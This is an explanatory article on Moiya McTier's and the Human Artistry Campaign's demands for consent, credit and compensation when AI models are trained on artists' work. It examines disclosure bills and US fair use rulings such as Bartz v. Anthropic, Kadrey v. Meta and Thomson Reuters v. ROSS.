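# Moiya McTier on consent, credit and compensation for AI training data

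## Who is Moiya McTier, and what do they ask of AI developers?

Moiya McTier is an astrophysicist, folklorist and author in New York City. Since 2023 they have also advised and spoken for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI developers to get permission before they use artists' work. The dispute is about generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. Copyright covers much of that work, and developers have gathered a lot of it from the internet without asking permission. McTier calls their conditions for developers the three Cs: consent from the creator, credit for the creator, and compensation.

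At Harvard, McTier was the first person to major in both astrophysics and folklore, and in 2021 they became the first Black woman to earn a PhD from Columbia University's astronomy programme, according to Durrani (2023), in *Ask me anything*. Their doctoral research examined how planets might differ between parts of the galaxy. They also used machine learning as a researcher, according to *Moiya McTier*, a speaker biography from the technology trade show CES. Generative AI is a type of machine learning, so McTier has some acquaintance with the technology, though astronomy is very different from building image generators.

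McTier's first book, *The Milky Way* (2022), is written as the galaxy's autobiography. Their second, *Mothers of Invention* (2026), is a history of human creativity narrated by the Greek muses. In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *How the history of human creativity can help us navigate the age*, McTier said they wrote the second book partly because of their three years of work on artists' rights, and also because they dislike reboots and influencers who get more credibility than experts.

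The Campaign hired McTier in 2023 as its "explainer-in-chief", the columnist Peter Csathy reported in TheWrap's *Creators Now Have a Voice to Counter AI*. McTier's title is now senior advisor. Csathy described a coalition that operates by consensus, so McTier's quotations in press releases probably express positions that many organisations could accept. Long interviews give a better sense of McTier's own emphasis, but there are few of them.

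### The coalition and its principles

The Campaign began mostly as a music-industry effort. Its launch partners included the Recording Academy (which runs the Grammy Awards), the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, and trade bodies for record labels and music publishers. They presented their principles on 16 March 2023 at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, according to APA, a photographers' association that joined. Hollabaugh (2023) reported in *Human Artistry Campaign Formed To Encourage AI Principles* that the coalition had more than 40 members that month. Csathy counted 150 across 33 countries later that year, and more than 180 in the notes to a 2026 podcast episode with McTier, the brAIn's *AI Regulation Isn't Dead In D.C. (But It's Damn Close)*. Csathy also wrote in 2023 that the major film studios and streaming services had refused to sign the principles.

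*The Human Artistry Campaign*, published by A2IM, the trade body for independent record labels, gives the Campaign's seven principles in full. In the first, the Campaign accepts AI outright. It compares AI with piano rolls, synthesizers and drum machines, and welcomes uses such as scheduling, personal recommendations and payment systems.

The main demand on developers is in the third principle, which requires them to get the copyright owner's permission before training on a work, through "free-market licensing", and says creators and owners must keep "exclusive control" over how others use their content. Developers must also get permission for the content used to train any pre-trained model they adopt, so a start-up that builds a product on another company's model would be responsible for that company's training data. The fourth principle opposes new copyright exemptions for AI. The sixth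 calls for complete records of the works used in training and clear records of where each work came from and who owns it.

The Campaign's dealings with companies fit this position fairly well. In 2023 it admitted BandLab, a music technology company that uses AI, and McTier applauded the company's leadership. In June 2026 the Campaign sent a plane with the banner "Say no to Suno" over an investors' meeting in Santa Monica. Suno makes an AI song generator, and the protesters objected that such systems use artists' work without their agreement. The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message Directly* covered the protest sympathetically.

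### How a model learns, and where the works come from

A generative model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains training roughly as follows. The numbers start out random, so the output is meaningless. The developer feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, then repeats the process an enormous number of times. For an image generator, the examples are typically pictures with captions. The aim is for the model to learn patterns it can apply to new requests, rather than only memorise the examples.

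Before any of this, the developer needs copies of the works. Leading models need billions of inputs, often copyright works, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. Developers commonly get them by scraping, which means using software to visit websites and copy what it finds. Scraped collections made up 82% of the training mix, by weight, for OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model.

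Developers often describe such material as "publicly available". The Copyright Office cautions that this may mean only that it is on the internet, and gives the example of the Pile, a large text dataset. The Pile includes text from Wikipedia, which often carries a licence permitting reuse, but also Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Before training, developers clean the data to remove clutter such as "next" buttons, and this sometimes also removes the name of a work's author or owner.

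As an alternative, McTier and the Campaign propose licensing, in which the rights holder permits the use of a work on agreed terms, usually for payment. The Campaign explained the idea in a January 2026 press release for an advertising drive, which the musicians' union magazine Allegro ran as *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026). Under such a licence, the creator is paid for specified uses, and all other uses stay off limits. In the release, McTier recommends licensing as "a path to a mutually beneficial outcome for all".

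### The three Cs and "maximizing choice"

The three Cs slogan is central to the case but thinly documented. In Csathy's 2023 interview, the phrase comes up in connection with that year's Hollywood strikes, where the Campaign backed the writers and actors on consent, compensation and credit. Csathy's 2026 podcast notes give the same trio as the framework that ethical AI requires. Both passages are summaries by Csathy, the interviewer, and neither specifies what would count as credit or how much compensation would be enough.

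McTier gave their fullest statement in their own words to *Scientific American*. For them, they said, "it all boils down to maximizing choice". An artist "should get to choose if their work is ingested by a model", and a reader or viewer should be able to choose whether to spend time on something made with AI. McTier also described the laws they are pushing for, which would let people know when something is AI-made and what type of art went into training the model, require artists' consent before training, and protect a person's name, voice and likeness from digital copying. The last is a separate demand and the subject of *Inside the NO FAKES Act*, a SAG-AFTRA podcast on which McTier appeared.

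Payment is missing from that list. The omission may mean little, since this was a short answer in a conversation about a book, and McTier also supports licensing, which involves payment. But the omission fits the argument. If choice is what matters, an artist can ask for money in exchange for consent, but a developer can't substitute payment for consent.

Consent and compensation are separate issues, and a higher fee would answer only complaints about price. One artist might refuse any sum because they dislike the technology or don't want a machine making pictures in their style. Another might let a university use all their work for free but still refuse a company. When the Copyright Office asked for comments, Jennifer Unruh argued that forcing visual artists to license their work would undermine their expressive rights, including the right not to speak. The National Music Publishers' Association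 objected that forced licensing would take away its members' power to choose their business partners as well as to set their prices.

"Maximizing choice" is an incomplete argument, however. Artists make many choices about their work, but they cannot veto everything other people do with it. A painter, for example, cannot stop a student from learning technique from a canvas. McTier also needs the claim that artists are entitled to refuse the use of their work for training, and technology companies deny this. CCIA, one of their trade associations, told the Copyright Office that readers do not pay for learning from a book, and that AI systems should not have to pay for learning from a website. In the United States, that disagreement depends largely on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

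McTier seems to value credit more as honest record-keeping than as a route to fame. In the same *Scientific American* interview, they complained that audiences now care more about the artist than the art, and recommended the old idea of genius as a spirit that visits a person. These views are in slight tension with asking for credit, but probably don't contradict it, because recording whose pictures trained a model is very different from celebrity worship.

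### One illustrator under four rules

Suppose an illustrator has 300 pictures on a portfolio website, and a company that is building an image generator wants them.

If the law allows free scraping, the company copies the illustrator's pictures and trains on them without consent, credit or compensation. The illustrator may never find out.

Under an opt-out rule, the company may use the pictures unless the illustrator objects, so the illustrator has to hear about the scheme in time. Ed Newton-Rex has run such schemes for AI companies, and he signed the same 2024 statement against unlicensed training as the Campaign did. He said in *Can artists protect their work by suing AI companies?* (Yavuz, 2024) that most people miss even the best-run schemes, because they never hear of the offer or overlook the email. Fans may also have reposted the pictures on sites where the illustrator's objection has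 no effect. The UK government favoured an exception with an opt-out in 2024 but had dropped it as the preferred option by 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. An opt-out rule delivers consent only in part, because silence counts as a yes. It brings no payment by itself, though an illustrator who has objected can then bargain.

Under a compulsory licence with a fixed fee, by contrast, the law lets the company use the pictures and makes it pay a set amount for each, and the illustrator cannot refuse. A department of the Indian government proposed a similar scheme in December 2025. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) describes a mandatory licence over all lawfully accessed works, with royalties based on revenue instead of a fixed fee and paid only to creators who register. Royalties would begin only once the developer commercialised its tool,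 according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI Copyright Licensing One Nation One License One Payment Framework* (2025). An illustrator who had not registered would therefore receive no compensation, the only one of the three Cs this design is meant to secure.

Most of those who addressed such a system in comments to the US Copyright Office opposed it or were worried about it. Creators' groups feared losing control of their work, and technology companies said they should not need any licence. The Office preferred to let voluntary licensing develop, according to the summary in AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025).

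With opt-in, the company has to ask first and treat no reply as a refusal. The illustrator can name a price, offer 20 of the pictures, give them all away or refuse. This secures consent, at least formally, but credit and compensation depend on the deal. A well-known illustrator may get both a fee and a credit line, while one who clicked through a website's terms of service may have agreed to training and get neither.

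| Rule | Consent | Credit | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free scraping | No | No | No |
| Opt-out | In part | No | Only if the illustrator objects and then bargains |
| Compulsory licence | No | Only if the law adds it | Yes, at a rate the law sets |
| Opt-in | Yes | Only if the deal includes it | Only if the deal includes it |

Provisions for credit are consistently weaker than those for consent and compensation. Credit needs its own disclosure rules, and McTier has discussed one proposal, the TRAIN Act, a US bill on data transparency.

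### Which rule does the Campaign want?

Press accounts differ on whether the Campaign wants an opt-in or an opt-out system. Csathy wrote in 2023 that it was seeking an opt-in system, though that was his wording, not McTier's. But in IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft*, an article on the January 2026 launch, the Campaign insists that creators keep a right to opt out of AI training altogether. Taken alone, that sounds like the system Newton-Rex calls unfair.

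The Campaign's original release mostly clarifies what it means by opting out. The sentence about opting out directly follows a definition of licensing that rules out unauthorised use. If nobody may train on a work without a licence, then opting out "altogether" most naturally means granting no licence to anyone. The third principle supports this reading, since it makes developers responsible for ensuring that the copyright owner has approved and licensed all training content. Allied groups understand the demand the same way. The Authors Guild's *Join Us Today* describes it as no training on unlicensed creative work, and the Copyright Alliance's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026), published in IPWatchdog, refers to licensing by willing buyers and sellers. The Campaign is in effect asking for opt-in, although its principles never use the term. The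 release's wording was still careless, given what "opt-out" means to legislators.

A right to opt out would add something to an opt-in rule in one situation, when the copyright owner agrees to training but the artist does not. The third principle requires permission from the copyright owner, who is often a record label or publisher. A label could license its whole catalogue for training, and a singer who objected would need a separate right to withdraw. McTier talks about the artist's choice, but the principles give "exclusive control" to creators and copyright owners together, with no rule for what happens when they disagree.

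## How could creators find out that their work was used, and be credited?

An illustrator who doesn't know that a company trained AI on their pictures can't refuse, ask for payment or sue. McTier's three Cs therefore depend on transparency, though it isn't one of them. In January 2026 McTier backed a US bill, the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act, in a statement that Rep. Madeleine Dean's office released with the bill. McTier said it would "allow effective recourse for creative works that have been used without consent". The bill would help artists discover and challenge past uses of their work, but it wouldn't give them the choice beforehand that McTier wants them to have.

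McTier had made a similar argument in April 2024, when then-Representative Adam Schiff proposed an earlier disclosure bill. The Directors Guild of America's *DGA Endorses Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act* (2024) quotes McTier as saying that AI companies "should stop hiding the ball when they copy creative works". McTier added that clear rules on record-keeping would also help licensing.

Allied groups have explained the link between transparency and the other demands more fully than McTier has. Jen Jacobsen of the Artist Rights Alliance argued that without transparency, artists can't control how others use their work or get paid for it. Her statement appears in a set of endorsements for another bill, published as *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis’ Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The Music Artist Coalition, also quoted there, has its own three Cs, with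 "clarity" in place of credit.

How much a developer should disclose is less settled. McTier told Scientific American that people should learn "what type of art" trained a model. A company could satisfy that with a phrase like "illustrations from public websites", which might interest a customer but wouldn't tell illustrators whether their work was used. The Campaign's sixth principle, in RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), is far stricter. It requires complete records of the works, performances and likenesses a developer used, and of how the developer used them. McTier's support for the TRAIN Act suggests that they too want more disclosure than their interview answer implies.

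### The TRAIN Act: records on request

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), would create a new kind of subpoena, a legal order to hand over records.

A copyright owner, or someone acting for them, takes a draft subpoena and a declaration to the clerk of any federal district court. In the declaration, the owner swears that they believe in good faith that the developer trained on at least part of one of their works, that they want the records to find out whether it did, and that they will use the records only to protect their rights.

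If the paperwork is in order, the clerk must sign the subpoena. The owner's belief must be sincere but needs no proof, and no judge weighs the evidence at this stage. The developer must then "expeditiously" hand over copies of the works, or records good enough to identify them with certainty, though the bill sets no deadline in days.

If the developer doesn't comply, a court will presume that it copied the work unless it proves otherwise. The usual federal rules for enforcing subpoenas also apply. The developer could still argue that the copying was lawful, since not all copying is infringement. A court can also penalise anyone who requests a subpoena in bad faith.

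The sponsors modelled this on an existing process for internet piracy, according to *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026). Its main attraction is that an artist could see the records without filing an infringement suit, as Tracey Armstrong of the Copyright Clearance Center pointed out in the release from Dean's office. Suing is very expensive, and the artist might learn only that the company never used their work.

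The bill has some large gaps. Owners can ask only about their own works and must send a separate subpoena to each developer. Owners can't share the records without authorisation, so artists would struggle to compare what they find. The bill also doesn't require developers to keep records, and it is unclear whether a company that truthfully replies that it has none would be refusing to comply. Senator Peter Welch, a sponsor, said that creators should get compensation when a model has used their work, but the bill doesn't provide for payment.

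### The CLEAR Act: a public notice before release

Under the TRAIN Act, developers don't have to report anything until an owner asks. The *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (CLEAR Act), which Schiff (now a senator) and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would instead require anyone who uses a dataset to train or release a generative model to notify the head of the US Copyright Office without being asked. The notice would have to include a "sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work" in the dataset, and a link to the dataset if it is public. The Office would publish all the notices in an online database.

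For a new model, the notice is due at least 30 days before release or commercial use, and commercial use includes use inside a company. The bill also covers existing models, but their notices might arrive about 13 months after it becomes law. The Act takes effect 180 days after enactment, the Office then has 180 days to write regulations, and developers have 30 days after that.

The 30 days for a new model are counted back from its release, and by then the company has already copied the pictures and trained on them. So even this bill would give the illustrator a month's warning at best, without a chance to refuse.

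If a developer uses a work without filing the notice, the work's owner can sue. The court may impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure, up to $2.5 million a year for any one developer, which would be a minor expense for a leading AI company. The money goes to the Copyright Office. The remedies outside the cap are probably stronger. The court can order the developer to pay the owner's legal fees and to stop using the work until it files the notice. Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026), a law firm analysis, compares the scheme to a bounty and notes that the penalty applies whether or not the use infringed copyright.

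The bill covers only works registered with the Copyright Office, plus some older sound recordings. US copyright begins automatically when an artist makes a work, and many artists never register. If the illustrator from the earlier example hasn't registered any of their 300 pictures, a developer could leave them all out. The TRAIN Act doesn't require registration, so it may be more useful to a small creator even though it appears weaker.

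McTier and the Campaign don't appear among the CLEAR Act's published supporters. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators’ Work* (2026) lists 34 endorsers, including Campaign members such as SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy, but not the Campaign itself. The endorsements Schiff's office released the next day include none from McTier. McTier and the Campaign probably don't disagree with the bill, since both supported its forerunner, Schiff's 2024 bill. They did formally endorse the TRAIN Act.

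Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still listed the TRAIN Act as a proposal, and PolicySoup's tracker page *CLEAR Act* puts that bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Any bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. McTier seems realistic about the pace. Notes published by the speakers' bureau WWSG on a 2026 podcast with them describe federal legislation as slow but not dead, with growing support from both parties for the TRAIN Act.

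The White House could be an obstacle. In March it urged Congress to do nothing that would affect how courts decide whether training is fair use, Giella reported. Neither bill would settle that question, so supporters can argue that disclosure is compatible with the White House's position.

### Does any law already require disclosure?

Dean's office said in January that few AI companies share how they train their models and "nothing in the law requires them to do so". As written, that was wrong, because a California law, AB 2013, had taken effect three weeks before the House bill was introduced, going by the introduction date Chen gives in a post for a Berkeley law journal. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought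 or licensed them.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, with a lower threshold for small companies.

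Blackburn's office came much closer to the truth in April, when it said that no current law makes companies disclose training materials "to creators". The illustrator might learn from California's summary that a model was trained on copyrighted pictures from the web, but not whose they were. The European summary might name a large portfolio-hosting site, but probably not a personal website with 300 pictures on it. Both laws partly meet McTier's request in *Scientific American* to know the type of art behind a model, but neither provides the complete records in the Campaign's principles.

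| Measure | What the developer discloses | Who sees it | Could the illustrator find their own pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act (proposed) | Records of the requester's works | The requester, in confidence | Yes, if the developer kept records |
| CLEAR Act (proposed) | A summary of each registered work | The public | Only registered ones |
| California's AB 2013 | A general summary of datasets | The public | No |
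| EU AI Act | Main datasets and most-scraped domains | The public | No, but perhaps the site that hosts them |

### Trade secrets, volume and missing owners

Developers treat the make-up of their training data as a trade secret, because how they choose and clean data helps make one model better than another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this argument when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. The objection has some force against the CLEAR Act, which would let competitors read every notice. It is weaker against the TRAIN Act, under which each owner learns only about their own works and must keep the answer confidential.

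A settlement between book authors and the AI company Anthropic offers a sort of compromise. In a speech, the music lawyer Chris Castle complained that the list of works in the case is a trade secret, which authors can search but not read (Castle 2025, in *Music in the Digital Age*). He thought it absurd that authors have to say what they think the company took before they can find out what it did take. But for an individual who only wants to check their own work, a free search tool would be quicker than a subpoena.

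The burden of listing millions of works is a more practical problem. Allied groups reply that the companies that chose to copy so much should bear it. Bria, an AI company that endorsed the CLEAR Act, says it trains entirely on licensed content with attribution built in. This suggests that good records are possible, at least for a developer that licenses everything from the start, though Bria also stands to gain if its competitors have to do the same. Snell & Wilmer already advise developers to log all their training material in case the bill passes. That is reasonable advice for future models, but it is much harder to follow for a dataset scraped years ago.

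Even with a perfect log of files, a developer may not know who owns them. A scraped picture often comes without the artist's name, or from a fan's page instead of the artist's. The CLEAR Act would make the developer work out which files match registered works. Castle, who is firmly on the artists' side, gives some evidence that this is hard. The Anthropic settlement covered only books with an ISBN and a copyright registration, and someone had to build a database connecting the two because none existed, while pictures don't even have ISBNs. The TRAIN Act largely avoids the problem because the owner supplies the works to look for.

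### Credit for training, and credit for an output

Credit could mean naming everyone whose work is in the training data, or naming the people whose work shaped a particular song or picture. McTier hasn't said which they want. The American Federation of Musicians, a union that belongs to the Campaign, has been more specific. It demands on its campaign site, *Human Made Human Paid*: "We should be named if our work is used to train!"

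Naming people in this way is feasible if the records exist, but a list of works may not be enough. According to The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), the union made its demand in a dispute with the major record labels, seeking attribution for the musicians who played on recordings the labels have licensed to AI companies. A notice that gave only a song's title and label would leave out the session drummer. The full credits for a model trained on millions of works would be too long to read, so they would be useful mainly for searching. That fits McTier's apparent view of credit as honest record-keeping.

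Such records depend on provenance, the documented history of where a work came from and who owns it. McTier was on the programme for a September 2025 panel in Washington called "AI Provenance Is the Cornerstone of Legitimate AI Licensing", according to The Trichordist's *Save the Date! @ArtistRights Institute and American University Kogod School to host* (2025). Castle, the moderator, later confirmed that McTier took part but didn't report what they said.

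Watermarks and online content identifiers date from the 1990s, and the current work is to make the various systems compatible, chiefly through an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, according to the panel transcript *Copyright and Tech Paper Trail* (2025). A label of this kind can keep the illustrator's name attached to their picture, provided nobody removes it. On a generated picture, a label can show that a machine made it, but not which training pictures influenced it.

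The Campaign wants that as well. Its sixth principle calls for standards for technologies that "identify the input used to create AI-generated output", and for labels on purely AI-made content that describe all the inputs. This is much harder than keeping a list. Each example changes the model only slightly, so a finished picture usually reflects a tiny influence from each of a huge number of works. The cleanest test would be to train the model again without the illustrator's 300 pictures and see whether the output changed. Doing that for every artist would be too expensive, so researchers try to estimate the answer mathematically.

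Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom wrote in *MAGIC* (2025) that, for large models, estimates from existing methods often match the true effect only weakly. Their own method's estimates came close to the true effect in experiments, but on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

A simpler approach is to look for matching text. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds word-for-word matches between a language model's answer and its training data within seconds. It works because the institute publishes its models' training data, and an outsider couldn't do the same for a model with secret data. Its developers also warn that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the output, since a common phrase may occur in thousands of places. An imitation of an illustrator's style might not copy any part of a picture exactly, so a search for exact matches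 would miss it.

A developer that kept proper records could therefore credit the illustrator now as one of the people whose work it trained on. A claim that a particular generated picture is, say, 2% theirs would be much harder to justify, and so would any payment based on that figure.

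## Does McTier's case survive the fair use defence?

McTier's moral case can survive even if courts rule that training is fair use, because artists can object to a use even if it is legal. The legal case for making developers ask first is weaker. In June 2025 two federal judges in California sided with AI companies on training itself, although one thought that most such training was probably illegal and that the authors suing had argued badly. Authors won a very large settlement from Anthropic, but over pirated copies rather than training.

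McTier doesn't appear to have argued the law in any detail. In the January 2026 statement that IPWatchdog printed, they accused AI companies of exploiting artists' craft and using creative works "without authorization". The notes to their 2026 episode of the brAIn mention unlicensed data but not fair use. The Campaign's own materials go further, calling the practice illegal and "theft". McTier's wording is safer because most scraping is plainly unauthorised whatever the courts decide, but copying that counts as fair use isn't infringement.

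McTier also said that AI companies are "endangering artists' careers". This is the closest McTier comes to a legal argument, because harm to the market for a work matters a great deal in fair use.

### The four factors

Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to show that its copying was fair. Judge Vince Chhabria set out the test in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025). Judges weigh four factors together:

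- **The purpose and character of the use.** A use is "transformative" if it adds something new, with a different purpose from the original. That favours the developer, while a commercial motive counts somewhat against it.
- **The nature of the copied work.** Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
- **The amount copied**, compared with the whole work.
- **The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.** The Supreme Court has called this the most important factor.

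The second factor favours the illustrator with 300 pictures online, because the pictures are creative. The third seems to as well, since the company copies each picture whole, but judges often excuse that if the purpose requires it. Most of the argument is therefore about purpose and market harm.

Consent and credit aren't among the statutory fair use factors. If a use is fair, the developer doesn't need permission, even from an artist who has already refused.

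### Is training transformative?

Developers say their systems study existing works to learn how to create new content, according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025). People read a novel for pleasure or instruction, whereas a language model can edit an email or write computer code. On this view, copying the novel to build the model serves a different purpose from the novel's own.

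Both California judges found the training transformative. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called it "exceedingly transformative" (Michigan Public, 2025). Two days later, Judge Chhabria called Meta's training of its Llama models highly transformative. He noted that several authors suing Meta had used language models themselves, for things like recipes and tax advice.

A group of law professors supporting the authors argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading it, so the purpose is the same as any reader's. Chhabria rejected this because a model learns by predicting missing words, billions or trillions of times, which isn't how people read. His objection also applies to technology companies, which use the same comparison to argue that they shouldn't have to pay.

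The authors also complained that Llama could imitate their writing. Chhabria replied that copyright protects expression, not style. This is a problem for an illustrator whose main objection is that a machine can now make pictures in their style. It is also a problem for McTier, since the podcast notes list imitating an artist's style among the dangers of AI.

Artists may still have a better argument than novelists on this factor. In a footnote, Chhabria said that training would be less transformative, though probably still somewhat transformative, if the developer designed the model to make works that compete with the originals. A general chatbot has many other uses, but image and song generators mostly make pictures and songs.

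Rights holders think Alsup, in particular, was too generous. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* says he misread Warhol v. Goldsmith, in which the Supreme Court said in 2023 that a copy with the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it.

### Did it matter that the books were pirated?

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* in Bartz, Anthropic downloaded millions of books free from pirate sites and also bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned the pages.

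Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with more convenient digital ones. The Authors Guild objects that courts have previously held that changing a work's format isn't transformative. Alsup didn't excuse the pirated copies, however. Anthropic had kept them in a permanent "central library", including books it had decided never to train on again, according to extracts published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). He ordered a trial on damages. He also wrote that pirating a book that was otherwise available would be infringement even if the company immediately used it for training and then discarded it, but he didn't rest his decision on that.

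Meta's conduct looks at least as bad. It first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. The talks went slowly, partly because the rights usually belonged to individual authors rather than their publishers. In spring 2023, after the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from Library Genesis, a pirate site that Anthropic had also used. It gave up on licensing after confirming that the site held most of what certain publishers could offer.

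Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta on training. He reasoned that ruling out fair use because the downloads were piracy assumes the answer, since whether the copying was unlawful depends on whether it was fair use. He thought the source of the books could be relevant to bad faith but, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, it didn't "move the needle" here. He left a separate claim, that Meta had also passed the books on to other downloaders, for later.

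Even Alsup's stricter approach gives McTier very little of what she asks for. Anthropic bought mostly used books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, and authors normally earn nothing when someone resells a book. Alsup would therefore consider it fair use for a developer to buy a second-hand novel, scan it and train on it without consent, credit or compensation.

The illustrator may be in a worse position than the novelists. The illustrator posted their pictures on a public website, and a company that copies them from there hasn't used a pirate library, so Alsup's ruling on pirated books probably wouldn't help the illustrator.

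### Market harm and lost licence fees

The two judges disagreed most about market harm. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which might also produce an explosion of competing books. He said copyright law isn't concerned with that sort of competition.

Chhabria thought this was a bad analogy because a teacher helps one child at a time to write, while one person with a model can produce countless books with very little effort. He called the resulting harm market dilution and didn't expect it to affect all books equally. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep selling, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not, and the typical romance or spy novel could also suffer.

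This is roughly the legal version of McTier's point about careers. But the authors suing Meta barely raised it and gave no evidence that Llama's output would reduce their sales, so they lost. Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only those 13 authors and didn't establish that Meta's training was lawful. The Authors Guild complains that in Bartz, Alsup considered fair use before the two sides had finished gathering evidence, especially about harm.

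Chhabria seems right that scale matters, but Alsup also has a point, since copyright usually protects authors from copies of their books, not from rivals who write their own. Causation is also a problem. Even if the illustrator shows that publishers now generate book covers they used to commission, the company could reply that its model would be just as good without those 300 pictures, and it would probably be correct. Dilution makes most sense as a claim about training on everybody's work at once, so it fits poorly with a lawsuit by one artist.

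The authors also argued that Meta had deprived them of the fees they could have charged for training. Chhabria rejected this argument, as Alsup had in Bartz. It is circular, because an artist loses a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one, and that is the question the court is trying to decide.

This weakens one of the Campaign's main arguments, that existing licensing deals show that AI companies "know the law and recognize the market". A company might pay for convenience, better files or freedom from lawsuits even if the law didn't require it to. But in an earlier case against the legal research company ROSS Intelligence, Judge Stephanos Bibas, unlike the Californian judges, did recognise a market for training licences, as the law firm Klehr Harrison pointed out.

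Even a win on market harm might not give artists the choice McTier wants. Chhabria expected that a developer who lost on fair use would usually pay for a licence and carry on, and would have to stop only if it couldn't or wouldn't pay. All 13 authors said they were open to licensing, and he seems to have had such owners in mind rather than artists who wouldn't sell at any price.

### The ROSS ruling

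On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the case as the first about AI training to be decided by a US appeals court.

ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. ROSS's contractors used thousands of them to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each matched with passages from court opinions. The appeals judges upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

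ROSS argued that its customers saw only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes. By Brinsa's account, the judges found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both products helped people find relevant law. ROSS also pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes. The judges replied that each headnote is a complete work, and that ROSS could have written its questions from the millions of free opinions it already had.

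The ruling leaves open whether fair use covers generative AI, because ROSS's system wrote nothing new and ROSS openly meant to replace the product it had copied from. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), who wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Bibas, whose decision the judges were reviewing, had likewise written that the case before him involved only non-generative AI, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

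Advocates on both sides think the *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* ruling matters anyway. The Copyright Alliance's Madigan (2026) says its fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance complains that the judges did "a disservice to fair use", in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to come up almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

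The focus on what the finished product is for is probably the most useful part of the ROSS case for artists. A company that sells generated book covers to publishers competes for the illustrator's customers, much as ROSS competed for Westlaw's. The company would answer that its covers are new pictures, while ROSS only found existing text. It's hard to say which argument a court would prefer, and the Third Circuit's decisions don't bind the federal courts in California.

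### What did the Anthropic settlement settle?

Anthropic agreed to settle Bartz before the trial over pirated copies. Deliberate infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work, so damages for 500,000 books could in theory have reached $75 billion.

Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025). It also agreed to destroy the pirated datasets. The final list had just over 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them by the time of final approval, Fortune (2026) reported. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*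 (2026).

An author may receive much less than $3,000. The lawyers at first sought 25% of the fund, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Lieff Cabraser (2025), one of the authors' law firms, explained that the default for most books was to split the money equally between author and publisher. On those terms the author would get about $1,125, before other costs.

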